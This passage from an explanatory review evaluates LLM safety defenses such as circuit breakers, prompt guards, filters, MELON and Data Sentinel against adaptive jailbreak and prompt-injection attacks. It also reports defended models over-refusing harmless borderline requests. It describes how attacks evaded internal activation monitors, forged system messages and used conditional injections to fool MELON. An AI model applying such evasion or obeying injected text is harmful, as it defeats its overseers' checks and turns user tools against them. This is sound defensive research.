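| Test | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with rerouting | Cygnet | Mistral | Mistral with rerouting | R2D2 |
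|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Average of all ten | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |

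R2D2 was trained only against GCG. It did slightly better than rerouting against that attack but far worse against PAIR and prefilling. This supports the idea that training on harmful outputs generalizes better than training on one kind of attack. Rerouting also reduced the models' abilities much less than R2D2 did. Mistral's average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests stayed at 65.4, and Llama-3's went from 68.8 to 68.3.

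Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Only some embedding attacks got past it, and it scored higher than the original Llama-3 on both general measures. Zou and colleagues say it reduced harmful output by roughly a factor of 100. The average in the table is closer to a factor of 50, which would still be a very large reduction if it held up.

The researchers extended circuit breakers to images and to agents, which are models that can take actions through software. For a model that accepts images, circuit breakers reduced compliance with harmful requests under attack with optimized images from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the researchers forced Llama-3 to begin its answer with a function call, it carried out 82% of harmful requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them.

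### What kind of test this was

Circuit breakers are part of the model's weights, so an optimizer such as GCG automatically runs against them. That makes the test harder than replaying old prompts, and Zou and colleagues went further than most by including attackers with full access to the model. However, they left the attacks largely unchanged. GCG and the embedding attack search for an input that makes the model begin by agreeing. A model with circuit breakers may well begin by agreeing and then become incoherent a few words later, so achieving the optimizers' goal no longer guarantees a harmful answer. The team does not seem to have considered what an attacker who had read the paper would optimize for.

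The researchers also chose the method's settings by its performance on static attack cases, or prompts prepared in advance, from HarmBench's validation set. Those behaviors are separate from the ones in the final test, but the researchers still picked the version of the defense that did best against fixed prompts. The attacks were unseen in that the training data contained none of them, but they were not entirely new to the people tuning the defense if the same methods had produced the validation prompts.

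In the same paper, separate models, each trained on one of six categories of harm, resisted requests in their own category well, but their protection against other categories depended on how close those were to the training data. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. So even if the defense worked regardless of an attack's form, it would still depend on the kinds of harm its developers had thought to include.

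The paper also reports a modest rise in false positives. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Llama-3's refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Zou and colleagues considered the increase acceptable because R2D2 refused 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

### Is it a hidden detector?

Before the code came out, a critic on the forum LessWrong suggested a simpler explanation of circuit breakers, that the model internally detects harmful text and then scrambles its own representations. If so, a developer could get the same protection from a probe, a small classifier that reads the representations and stops the answer when it detects harm. The critic estimated a 70% chance that a good probe would match or beat circuit breakers.

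A member of the team replied that they had considered detection but had not got around to trying it. The team then ran the comparison and added it to the paper, training probes on the same data as the circuit breakers and setting the thresholds so that false positives on WildChat were about equal. Over five tests on Llama-3, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral the rates were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The critic accepted that the prediction had failed.

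The gap is small on Mistral, though, and the probe did better there against the embedding attack (13.0% vs. 15.7%). Zou and colleagues point out that the probes faced an easier test, because the attacker did not know about them or optimize against them. A fair test of either approach would need an attacker who targets the detector.

If the critic is right, standard optimizers might struggle because, once the representations are scrambled, the gradients that guide the search may give little information about which change would help. An attacker could do better by targeting the internal decision that triggers the scrambling. A failed GCG run would then be weak evidence that no working prompt exists.

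### Repeating the embedding attack

In July 2024 two researchers repeated the embedding attack on the models that Zou and colleagues had released, addressing three weaknesses in the original attack. They replaced its optimizer, which was very sensitive to step size, with a less sensitive one. They also changed the search's starting point and had the model generate several answers per attack instead of one.

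| Version of the embedding attack | ASR, Mistral with rerouting | ASR, Llama-3 with rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several answers per attack | 100% | 100% |

Changing the optimizer and starting point alone more than tripled the attack success rate on Mistral and raised it more than fivefold on Llama-3. These changes required no extra computation, and the researchers did not tune the settings. The original success rates were low mostly because the search worked poorly.

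Allowing several answers makes it easier for the attacker to succeed, whatever the attack. This is a reasonable way to count, since real attackers can try again, but it means the 100% success rate is not directly comparable with the figures in the original table, where embedding attacks succeeded 92.1% of the time against undefended Mistral and 80.4% against undefended Llama-3. Even so, the defense stopped no attacks in the corrected test, after seeming to lower the success rate by more than 70 percentage points on each model.

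One row of the original table already suggested a problem with the embedding attack. On Mistral with rerouting, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and the embedding attack on only 15.7%. PAIR is limited to ordinary text, whereas an embedding attack can give the model any input vectors, including approximately those that PAIR's prompts would produce, so it should do at least as well. As with the adaptive attack that Jain and colleagues ran on their perplexity filter, the most likely explanation is that the search went wrong.

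The 100% result may matter less in practice, because the attack feeds the model arbitrary numbers and chatbot users can send only text. Only someone who runs the model on their own machine can do this, and that person could also retrain the model to stop refusing. The researchers cautioned that the threat model is very strong, and Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong in their own paper.

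Zou and colleagues had presented their embedding and representation attacks as stand-ins for worst-case attackers, and their defense's apparent resistance to them was the most impressive evidence that it would hold against unforeseen attacks. The re-test removes the embedding half of that evidence but does not affect the results for GCG, PAIR and the other text attacks.

### Changing what the attack aims for

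Another group published its own re-test the same month. The group used the model's weights to find prompts made of ordinary tokens, which are closer to what a user could send. They first changed the optimizer's goal. Many of the attacks in the original paper push a model to start its answer with one stock way of agreeing. When the group optimized for an opening that went straight into the substance of the request, the attack broke the model protected by circuit breakers. They described this as a moderate vulnerability.

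A commenter objected that the group had in effect tuned the attack on one example and then evaluated it on that same example, which gives little evidence of how often it would work. The commenter added that a person or another model has to write a suitable opening for each request, and that a developer could easily train against such openings. One of the group replied that the opening that worked had been very easy to find, since it was only the fourth they had tried. They wrote that there are many possible openings and that they had seen no model that came close to resisting all of them.

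Another commenter defended the single example, arguing that robustness concerns the worst case, so one failure counts. The objector cared more about how much extra work the defense makes for attackers. In the objector's view, the defense has achieved a lot if breaking a model with circuit breakers takes four times as many attempts as breaking an ordinary one and works less reliably. The objector also warned that people often think they have jailbroken a model when its answer lacks the details that would make it dangerous.

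One successful jailbreak doesn't show how often jailbreaks succeed. Zou and colleagues' table already has success rates above zero for most of the text attacks, so nobody disputed that some jailbreaks existed. The number of tries is more informative. If an optimizer fails with three openings and succeeds with the fourth, the goal it was given probably caused the earlier failures. To learn how much harder circuit breakers make an attack, someone would have to run the changed attack over many requests, on models with and without the defense, and count the attempts.

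The group's other attack was more effective. It takes a copy of the model that has been made more willing to produce harmful text and searches for a prompt that gives the defended model similar internal representations. The final attack uses only that prompt and doesn't tamper with the model's internals when it runs. The group reported that it broke the circuit breakers easily, even when the prompt also had to read fluently. The LessWrong critic had recommended a similar approach, targeting the representations that the defense acts on, and later cited the result as a better version of the attack they had in mind.

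### The price in refused requests

The same group measured how often the defended Llama-3 refuses harmless requests, using OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that sound dangerous but are not. Refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had found a much lower rate on WildChat, 6.2%, so a member of the group ran five models on both collections, using 200 non-toxic English requests from WildChat.

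| Model | Refused on WildChat | Refused on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The group member read the WildChat refusals and found that most had little to do with harm. For example, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the automatic judge labeled some ordinary answers as refusals. Claude's high refusal rate on WildChat therefore isn't a good baseline for judging circuit breakers, although Zou and colleagues had used it as one. OR-Bench concentrates on requests near the line between harmless and harmful, where a defense like this would be expected to go wrong.

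The group member suspected that the training had made the model react to alarming words instead of judging whole requests. The model refused someone who asked for help getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law", and someone who mentioned that a neighbor dealt drugs. Another commenter doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the model also correctly refused harmful requests phrased as euphemisms or translated into French. A third wondered whether refusing suspicious-sounding requests is a problem.

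The model refuses more than a third of borderline harmless requests, which at least makes the attack results harder to interpret. The simplest way to make a detector catch more attacks is to lower its threshold for flagging a request, and a model that refuses so many borderline requests will also refuse more jailbreaks. Part of the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% may come from a stricter line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, which a developer could also have achieved with ordinary refusal training. The probe comparison matched false positives on WildChat but not on borderline requests, where they seem to matter most.

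Even so, the group did not dismiss the method. The member who ran the refusal tests called it a major step forward in adversarial defense and thought it generalized better than most defenses they had seen.

A well-known jailbreaker reportedly got past Cygnet, the stronger model, about three hours after its developer, Gray Swan, released it in July. A member of the team that developed circuit breakers had already written that they had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, and that experienced jailbreakers they invited had found the model very hard to break. They added that the paper never claimed to end jailbreaks. Cygnet's reported average of 0.8% covers only ten tests, so it doesn't show how well the model resists other attacks, such as these hand-made ones.

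### Harmful answers from harmless-looking states

The argument for attack-agnostic protection depended on the assumption that harmful outputs come from a recognizable set of internal states. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker can get a harmful answer from a model without setting off monitors that flag harmful-looking representations.

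The better monitors caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks of a typical type while flagging 1% of harmless requests, although the researchers had never trained them on jailbreaks. Bailey and colleagues then optimized attacks both to elicit a harmful answer and to get a low score from the monitor. Some monitors went from catching 100% of attacks to catching none, and the attacks still jailbroke the model about 90% of the time.

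Circuit breakers raise no alarm, but if the critic's account is right, they contain something like a monitor. Bailey and colleagues attacked the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers using an embedding attack that aimed for more than simple agreement. One set of optimized numbers, reused for every request, succeeded on 95% of requests not used in the optimization. The original paper reported a much lower rate, and Bailey and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of goal.

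Bailey and colleagues then trained external monitors on the same model. Many of these monitors missed the successful attacks, even though the attacks were not optimized to avoid them. On ordinary Llama-3, attacks of this kind usually trigger the monitors. The researchers suggest that, to get past the circuit breakers, the attacks had to find representations that the model's internal mechanism does not detect as harmful, and that these also happened to fool the external monitors. They have no direct proof of this explanation, but it fits the results of the July re-tests.

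Monitors that read the model's representations of its answer as it wrote still caught most attacks, though with lower scores than before. One monitor that looks for unusual prompts did better on the model with circuit breakers than on the ordinary one, perhaps because the training makes harmful states more unusual and so easier to spot as outliers. When the researchers added evading the monitors to the attack's goal, the attack got past all of them and still jailbroke the model more than 75% of the time.

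Bailey and colleagues tested whether training a monitor on enough evasive attacks could cover all the ways a model represents harm. They let an attacker and a monitor take turns on ordinary Llama-3 for more than 70 rounds, retraining the monitor after each round on every attack so far. The monitor learned to catch all of those attacks, but the attacker kept finding new ones that evaded it. The researchers saw no clear sign that the monitor was gaining, though they can't rule out that the attacker would eventually run out of new attacks.

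Their attacks on circuit breakers used embeddings, so the caution about that threat model also applies here. They attacked monitors on ordinary Llama-3 with real text for only 20 requests. The evasion was partial, and they found no single piece of text that worked for many requests. They also found that a model made more mistakes when it had to write database code without triggering a detector for such code. An attacker who needs a long, technically correct answer may therefore find evasion harder than one who needs a few paragraphs.

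### What survives of the claims

There is good evidence that circuit breakers resist untuned attacks better than refusal training does. The gain appears on both models and for nearly every attack in the original table, and neither July re-test contradicts it. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a public list, or runs GCG without changing it, will fail far more often against a model with circuit breakers. A company that releases open models could add this protection with 20 minutes of training, provided it accepts the refusals on borderline requests. A probe trained on the same data would give much of the same benefit without changing the model.

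Circuit breakers have not provided the attack-agnostic protection claimed for them. Their training uses no attack prompts, which probably explains why they do better than R2D2 on unfamiliar attacks. But even in the first table, attack success rates on Mistral ranged from 0.0% for AutoDAN to 23.3% for PAIR, and protection fell much further when people changed the optimizer or its objective. The work of Bailey and colleagues suggests this is because the same harmful behavior seems to be reachable from many internal states and the training disrupts only some of them.

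The paper changed little in response to the re-tests. Zou and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, five months later. In the conference version, they still report 15.7% and 9.6% for the embedding attack and still call the approach attack-agnostic. They describe the embedding attack's threat model as unrealistic but do not mention that a better optimizer had raised the numbers.

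Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer, so those claims don't cover the multi-turn attacks that have also beaten circuit breakers. The embedding results left open whether text alone could reliably defeat the defense. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that it could, using a reinforcement-learning attack that succeeded on 100% of the requests they tried.

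## Twelve defenses attacked in one study, including prompt-based guards

The reinforcement-learning attack that beat circuit breakers was part of a larger study, in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published or commercial defenses with methods adapted to each. The figures here come from the version they released in October 2025. The USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer-security conference, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting. The 14 researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of them helped design StruQ, which was among the twelve defenses.

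The study tested only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, so most of the evidence concerns agents that read untrusted text rather than chatbot users who ask for forbidden help.

An earlier study, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), got past thirteen defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. The designers of those defenses had tested them with adaptive attacks, but the tests were incomplete. Carlini and Tramèr also worked on the 2025 study.

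### One loop, four kinds of attacker

The attacks all repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes one or more prompts, scores how close each came to success, selects the most promising, and updates how it generates the next batch. GCG's rounds of token swaps fit this pattern. An attacker can adapt the loop to a particular defense by changing the score, for example by giving no credit to a prompt that a filter would block.

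Nasr and colleagues used four versions of the loop:

- Gradients. They ran GCG much as its inventors published it, and only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training plays the attacker. It reads the part of the defense's paper that explains the method, tries a prompt, sees the defended model's response and a score, and tries again several times. Training then makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever scored well.
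- Search. A language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. A bare success-or-failure signal would leave the search nearly blind, so a second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times.
- People. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

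The reinforcement-learning attacker usually did badly at first. Against the Data Sentinel defense, its early attempts all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly succeeded, then quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of how the defense worked. A tester who stopped during the early failures would have recorded a success rate near zero.

### Results for all twelve

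Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents. A user gives the agent a task, such as listing who will attend an event. While doing it, the agent reads a calendar entry or message that contains an attacker's instruction to do something else, such as emailing a stranger. The software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. AgentDojo includes only fixed attacks, so Nasr and colleagues used one of its templates as the fixed test and then ran their own attacks on 80 scenarios.

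The AgentDojo rates in the table are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with each defense added, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The earlier figures for RPO, circuit breakers and Data Sentinel come from the defenses' original papers.

| Defense | Family | Attack type | ASR on fixed or earlier tests | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreak | 0% on Llama-2, 6% on GPT-4 | 96–98% |
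| Spotlighting | Prompt | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreak | 3.8% on Llama-3 | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | — | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
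| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret signal | Prompt injection | Near-zero missed attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Secret signal | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

The rows are not a ranking of the defenses, because the tasks, attack methods and definitions of success differ. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model's answer contained a chosen word, which is much easier to achieve than making an agent send an email.

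The fixed template succeeded only 30% of the time against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 28% and PromptGuard to 26%, so neither helped much, even on this easy test.

### Guards that add text to the prompt

The simplest prompt-based guard is the self-reminder, which Yueqi Xie and colleagues proposed for ChatGPT in 2023. It surrounds the user's request with reminders to answer responsibly. A developer can add one in minutes, but it is only more text for the model to take into account, along with whatever the attacker writes.

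RPO, or Robust Prompt Optimization, uses an optimizer to find more effective text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, add a suffix of 20 tokens after the user's input and choose the tokens much as GCG does, but with the aim of making a refusal more likely. They treat the problem as a contest between a suffix s and a jailbreak A applied to a harmful request x:

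choose s to minimize L_safe(A*(x), s), where A* is the jailbreak that minimizes L_adv(A(x), s)

L_adv is low when the model is likely to comply, and L_safe is low when it is likely to refuse. The program repeatedly picks the jailbreak that works best against the current suffix, then adjusts the suffix until the model tends to refuse again.

This builds some adaptive testing into the defense, but the program could pick from only three kinds of jailbreak: GCG, PAIR and a set of hand-written prompts. Zhou and colleagues prove that the suffix cannot increase the success of the attacks they optimized it against, and they argue that it will also protect against weaker ones. They acknowledge that protection may shrink against attacks stronger than those used in training, so their theory offers little assurance against a better optimizer.

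On JailbreakBench, RPO cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6% and GCG's to 0% on all six models. The headline result of 0% on Llama-2 was a smaller improvement, since PAIR had succeeded against that model only 4% of the time without RPO. Hand-written prompts still worked on Vicuna 70% of the time, down from 79%, even though they were among the attacks used to optimize RPO's suffix.

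There were already reasons to doubt the low figures. Zhou and colleagues scored these answers with Llama Guard, which missed three in five successful jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues compared it with human experts. On HarmBench, which has its own judge and a broader range of requests, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, and the average over six attacks fell from 19.2% to 15.7%.

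Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive test that let attackers optimize directly against RPO's suffix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20%, and GCG reached 1%. Neither attack succeeded on Llama-2. Nasr and colleagues then attacked RPO on HarmBench with GCG and reinforcement learning and reached success rates of 96% to 98%. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the gap is not a clean measure of the attackers' skill. But both used GCG, so the first test probably failed to break RPO because of how it ran the optimizer. Jain and colleagues' attack on their perplexity filter had the same problem.

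Spotlighting addresses prompt injection. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, start from the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of tokens, with no reliable boundary between them. They tried three ways to mark the document:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between them.
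- Datamarking puts a special character throughout the document, for instance in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

The Microsoft researchers tested these defenses on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarized the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with no defense, roughly half as often with delimiters, 3.1% of the time with datamarking, and 0.0% with encoding. Encoding made GPT-3.5 noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommended it only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

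This test is easy to score because the keyword either replaces the summary or doesn't, but it covers only attacks that openly contradict the user's request. Hines and colleagues found that putting a few example attacks in the prompt also cut the attack success rate below 5%. They distrusted that result because their examples and test documents both reflected attacks they already knew about, a concern that also applies to the keyword test.

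They also considered attackers who knew the defense. They advised against delimiters because anyone who learns the symbols can forge them. For datamarking, they recommended a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N, which is one in 3.2 million for five characters drawn from a set of 20.

These precautions protect the marker, but an attack can work without tampering with it. Many successful injections in the study present the attacker's action as a routine step needed to complete the user's request. A model can correctly treat such text as part of a document and still act on its claims about how the task works. Spotlighting identifies the text's source, which stops an attack only if the model then ignores every request in the text.

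A Google DeepMind team tested a version of spotlighting on email and reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it works mainly by interrupting how the model splits the attack's trigger phrases into tokens, which may explain its early success. The team expected it to do badly against attacks in some languages. If the team is right, spotlighting protects best against stock phrases, which the keyword test relied on, and offers little protection against an injection that works by giving a plausible reason.

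Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the genuine instruction comes last. This helps when the two instructions conflict, but an injection can avoid the conflict by posing as a step toward the user's goal. The search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against each guard on three of the four models Nasr and colleagues tried. When Spotlighting protected MetaSecAlign, the fixed template succeeded only 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 99% of the time.

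Hines and colleagues compared the underlying weakness to that of early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices, so hobbyists could imitate the tones to make free calls. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no simple way to do the same with current language models. They described the separation that spotlighting provides as not perfectly secure.

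### Training against known attacks

StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ trains a model to follow the instructions in one part of its input and ignore any in the part reserved for data. The reinforcement-learning attacker could write only in the data part, but in most attempts it got through by imitating system-level instructions there.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B that its developers trained against template injections, using tasks in which the model had no tools to call. AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded 35% of the time against the original Llama-3.3 and 5% against MetaSecAlign, though Nasr and colleagues give 2% elsewhere in the paper. The search attack succeeded 100% of the time against the original and 96% against MetaSecAlign. The typical successful search needed 14 queries against the original and 37 against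 MetaSecAlign, so the training made attacks harder to find but rarely prevented them.

The attack on circuit breakers ran on HarmBench and, unlike the July 2024 embedding attacks, used text that an ordinary user could type.

Nasr and colleagues conclude from all three defenses that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize. They cite a parallel in research on image classifiers, where only training that generated new attacks at every step gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. This explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than it fits circuit breakers, whose training includes no attack prompts.

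### Filter models

The four filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate models that screen the text an agent is about to read. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is proprietary. Companies like filters because they need no change to the main model, and one filter can serve many products.

The search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 90% of the time when Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard or Model Armor guarded the model, and 71% of the time when PIGuard did. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, without alarming words or open attempts to override the user.

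Better training data may not fix this. Hines and colleagues note that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when the user types it and an attack when it arrives in a document. They also describe accidental injections, where an assistant acts on instructions that someone wrote for a human reader. Whether a sentence is an attack therefore depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a classifier given only the text lacks that information. A filter that flags every request for action will also block a large share of real email.

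PIGuard's better score may reflect a tradeoff between robustness and usefulness. With PIGuard on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such a filter would stay as robust once someone tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

The search program received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, an advantage a real attacker might lack. An outsider probing a commercial product may learn only that a message had no effect. The human contestants didn't see the scores but still produced hundreds of successful injections against the filters.

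Nasr and colleagues also argue against simply stacking defenses. When they placed MetaSecAlign behind each of the four filters, the search still succeeded between 64% and 95% of the time. But they consider filters worth having because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Defenses that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON both run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has evidently diverted it, and the system flags the text as an attack. The developers trained the detector against attacks that tried to evade it and reported that it caught almost all attacks, including those optimized with GCG.

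Nasr and colleagues used the original paper's test, in which the attacker has to pass the check and also make the main model do a different task, such as judging whether a message is spam instead of judging its mood. Their attack kept the form of the task but redefined its terms, so that a message's mood became only a clue to whether it was spam. The detector could still repeat its key, because the text contained no instruction to stop what it was doing. The main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defense.

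MELON runs the agent twice. It records the agent's tool calls during the first, normal run. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the material that the tools returned. If the agent repeats any of the tool calls, something in that material must have prompted them, so MELON flags an injection. The title of the MELON paper describes the method as a provable defense.

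The check relies on an injection acting in both runs. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3 70B as the agent, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. Given the paper and the code, the attacker quickly discovered that an injection can be conditional, with one instruction for an agent that is summarizing and another for all other cases, and the success rate rose to 95%.

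Keeping MELON secret from the attacker reduced the attack success rate by 19 points, at least for this model, but an attacker who knew nothing about the defense still succeeded three times out of four.

### With and without the defense

For the AgentDojo defenses, Nasr and colleagues also attacked the same models with no defense. In the table, the query counts and completed tasks are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the query count is the median over successful searches. The last column is for GPT-5 Mini, which was the hardest model to attack.

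| Defense | Queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Search ASR on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 20 | 58% | 71% |

AgentDojo's fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of the defenses or with none. A new defense tested on this model with the template would therefore get a perfect score even if it did nothing. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

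The prompt-based guards barely reduced task completion on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Nasr and colleagues conclude that the guards add no robustness. That holds for Gemini, where the guards did not slow the search. On GPT-5 Mini, the search did 28 points worse against Spotlighting than against no defense. That gap is too large to dismiss easily, although single runs of the search vary a lot. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

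Their statement that all the filters substantially reduce usefulness also needs a qualification, because PromptGuard lowered Gemini's score by only two points. PromptGuard also did little to stop the fixed template, so it may rarely intervene.

### People against the search program

In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search program attacked the same combination of task, model and defense. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search program succeeded in 69% with its 800 queries. As a group, the contestants also needed fewer queries.

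The people had one advantage in this comparison, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario on which the program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that restarting the search several times would help the program considerably. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the program beat the other two. So the program performs roughly like a strong individual, though the contestants did not put equal effort into every scenario.

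At a glance, Nasr and colleagues saw no entirely new kind of attack among those the search produced. The attacks used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and forged system messages, all previously published techniques. Breaking these defenses apparently took persistence and feedback more than invention.

Nasr and colleagues also list the contest's success rates per submission, with and without a defense, for 30 pairings of a model and a defense. In 17 of them, submissions succeeded more often with the defense on. The defenses probably did not help the attackers. Each pairing used a single task, many submissions came from beginners, and a person who had beaten one version could reuse the prompt on the other. Rates per submission therefore depend heavily on who took part and how hard they tried, which makes them a poor way to compare defenses.

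MELON was the only defense that lowered the attack success rate fairly consistently, in five of six models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON relies on attackers being unaware of it, as the contestants were.

### Budget, judges and cost

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large budget, but this mattered less for the search attack on AgentDojo. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 13 to 46 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Both jailbreak defenses faced reinforcement learning, which is much more demanding because it trains an attacker model. A casual user could not easily repeat that attack, but someone with a research budget could.

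Judging errors are a bigger concern for the jailbreak results than for the others. In AgentDojo, software can check whether the agent sent the email, and when that check went wrong in the contest, human judges settled the appeals. On HarmBench, a classifier decides whether an answer is harmful, and the attacker used against RPO and circuit breakers was trained on a score that included the classifier's rating. Such an attacker can learn to produce answers that the classifier rates as harmful but that wouldn't be useful to a criminal.

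Nasr and colleagues saw this kind of failure against StruQ, where the attacker discovered that repeating a word many times makes a model more likely to echo it. This raised the score without showing anything meaningful about the defense. They warn that classifiers used as judges can be unreliable, and they recommend reading what an attack does instead of trusting a single number. Some of the successes against RPO and circuit breakers may therefore be weaker than the rates suggest, though only a very unreliable judge would make a robust defense appear to fail 96% of the time.

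The study does not give a dollar cost for each break. Its query counts cover only the search attack and leave out computing time, the researchers' work and the contestants' time. A company cannot tell from these results whether a defense raises an attacker's cost from one dollar to two or to a thousand. The attackers in these tests also did not risk losing access, whereas a provider might notice dozens of failed attempts from one account and close it.

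### Defenses that do not depend on the model's judgment

Nasr and colleagues did not test systems such as CaMeL, a family of prompt-injection defenses in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add a step. They explain that an attack that works by adding a step would be certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios, and that such systems suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. Several members of the team had helped design CaMeL, so they would know its weaknesses best.

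*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a convergence on enforcing security outside the model, with fixed rules that determine which actions an agent may take. Several of these systems reportedly stop nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. Since AgentDojo's own attacks are fixed, those results have the same limitation as the original claims for the twelve defenses. But an attacker who persuades the model still has to get past rules that the model cannot change, so there is more reason to expect these systems to withstand adaptive attacks, at least for actions that the rules cover.

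## Fixed and adaptive attacks compared on the same systems

When a defense paper reports an attack success rate near zero and a later paper reports 90%, part of the gap can come from the papers using different requests, judges or models. Several groups have removed most of these differences by running fixed and adaptive attacks on the same system.

Even on the same system, an adaptive attacker usually has several advantages at once over a fixed attack set. The attacker may know how the defense works, make more attempts, learn from each failure, hold a longer conversation or be more skilled, and a large gap in success rates doesn't show which of these caused it. A few experiments that change one factor at a time suggest that learning from the defended system's responses matters most, and that extra turns help against some models but not others.

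### People against automated attacks

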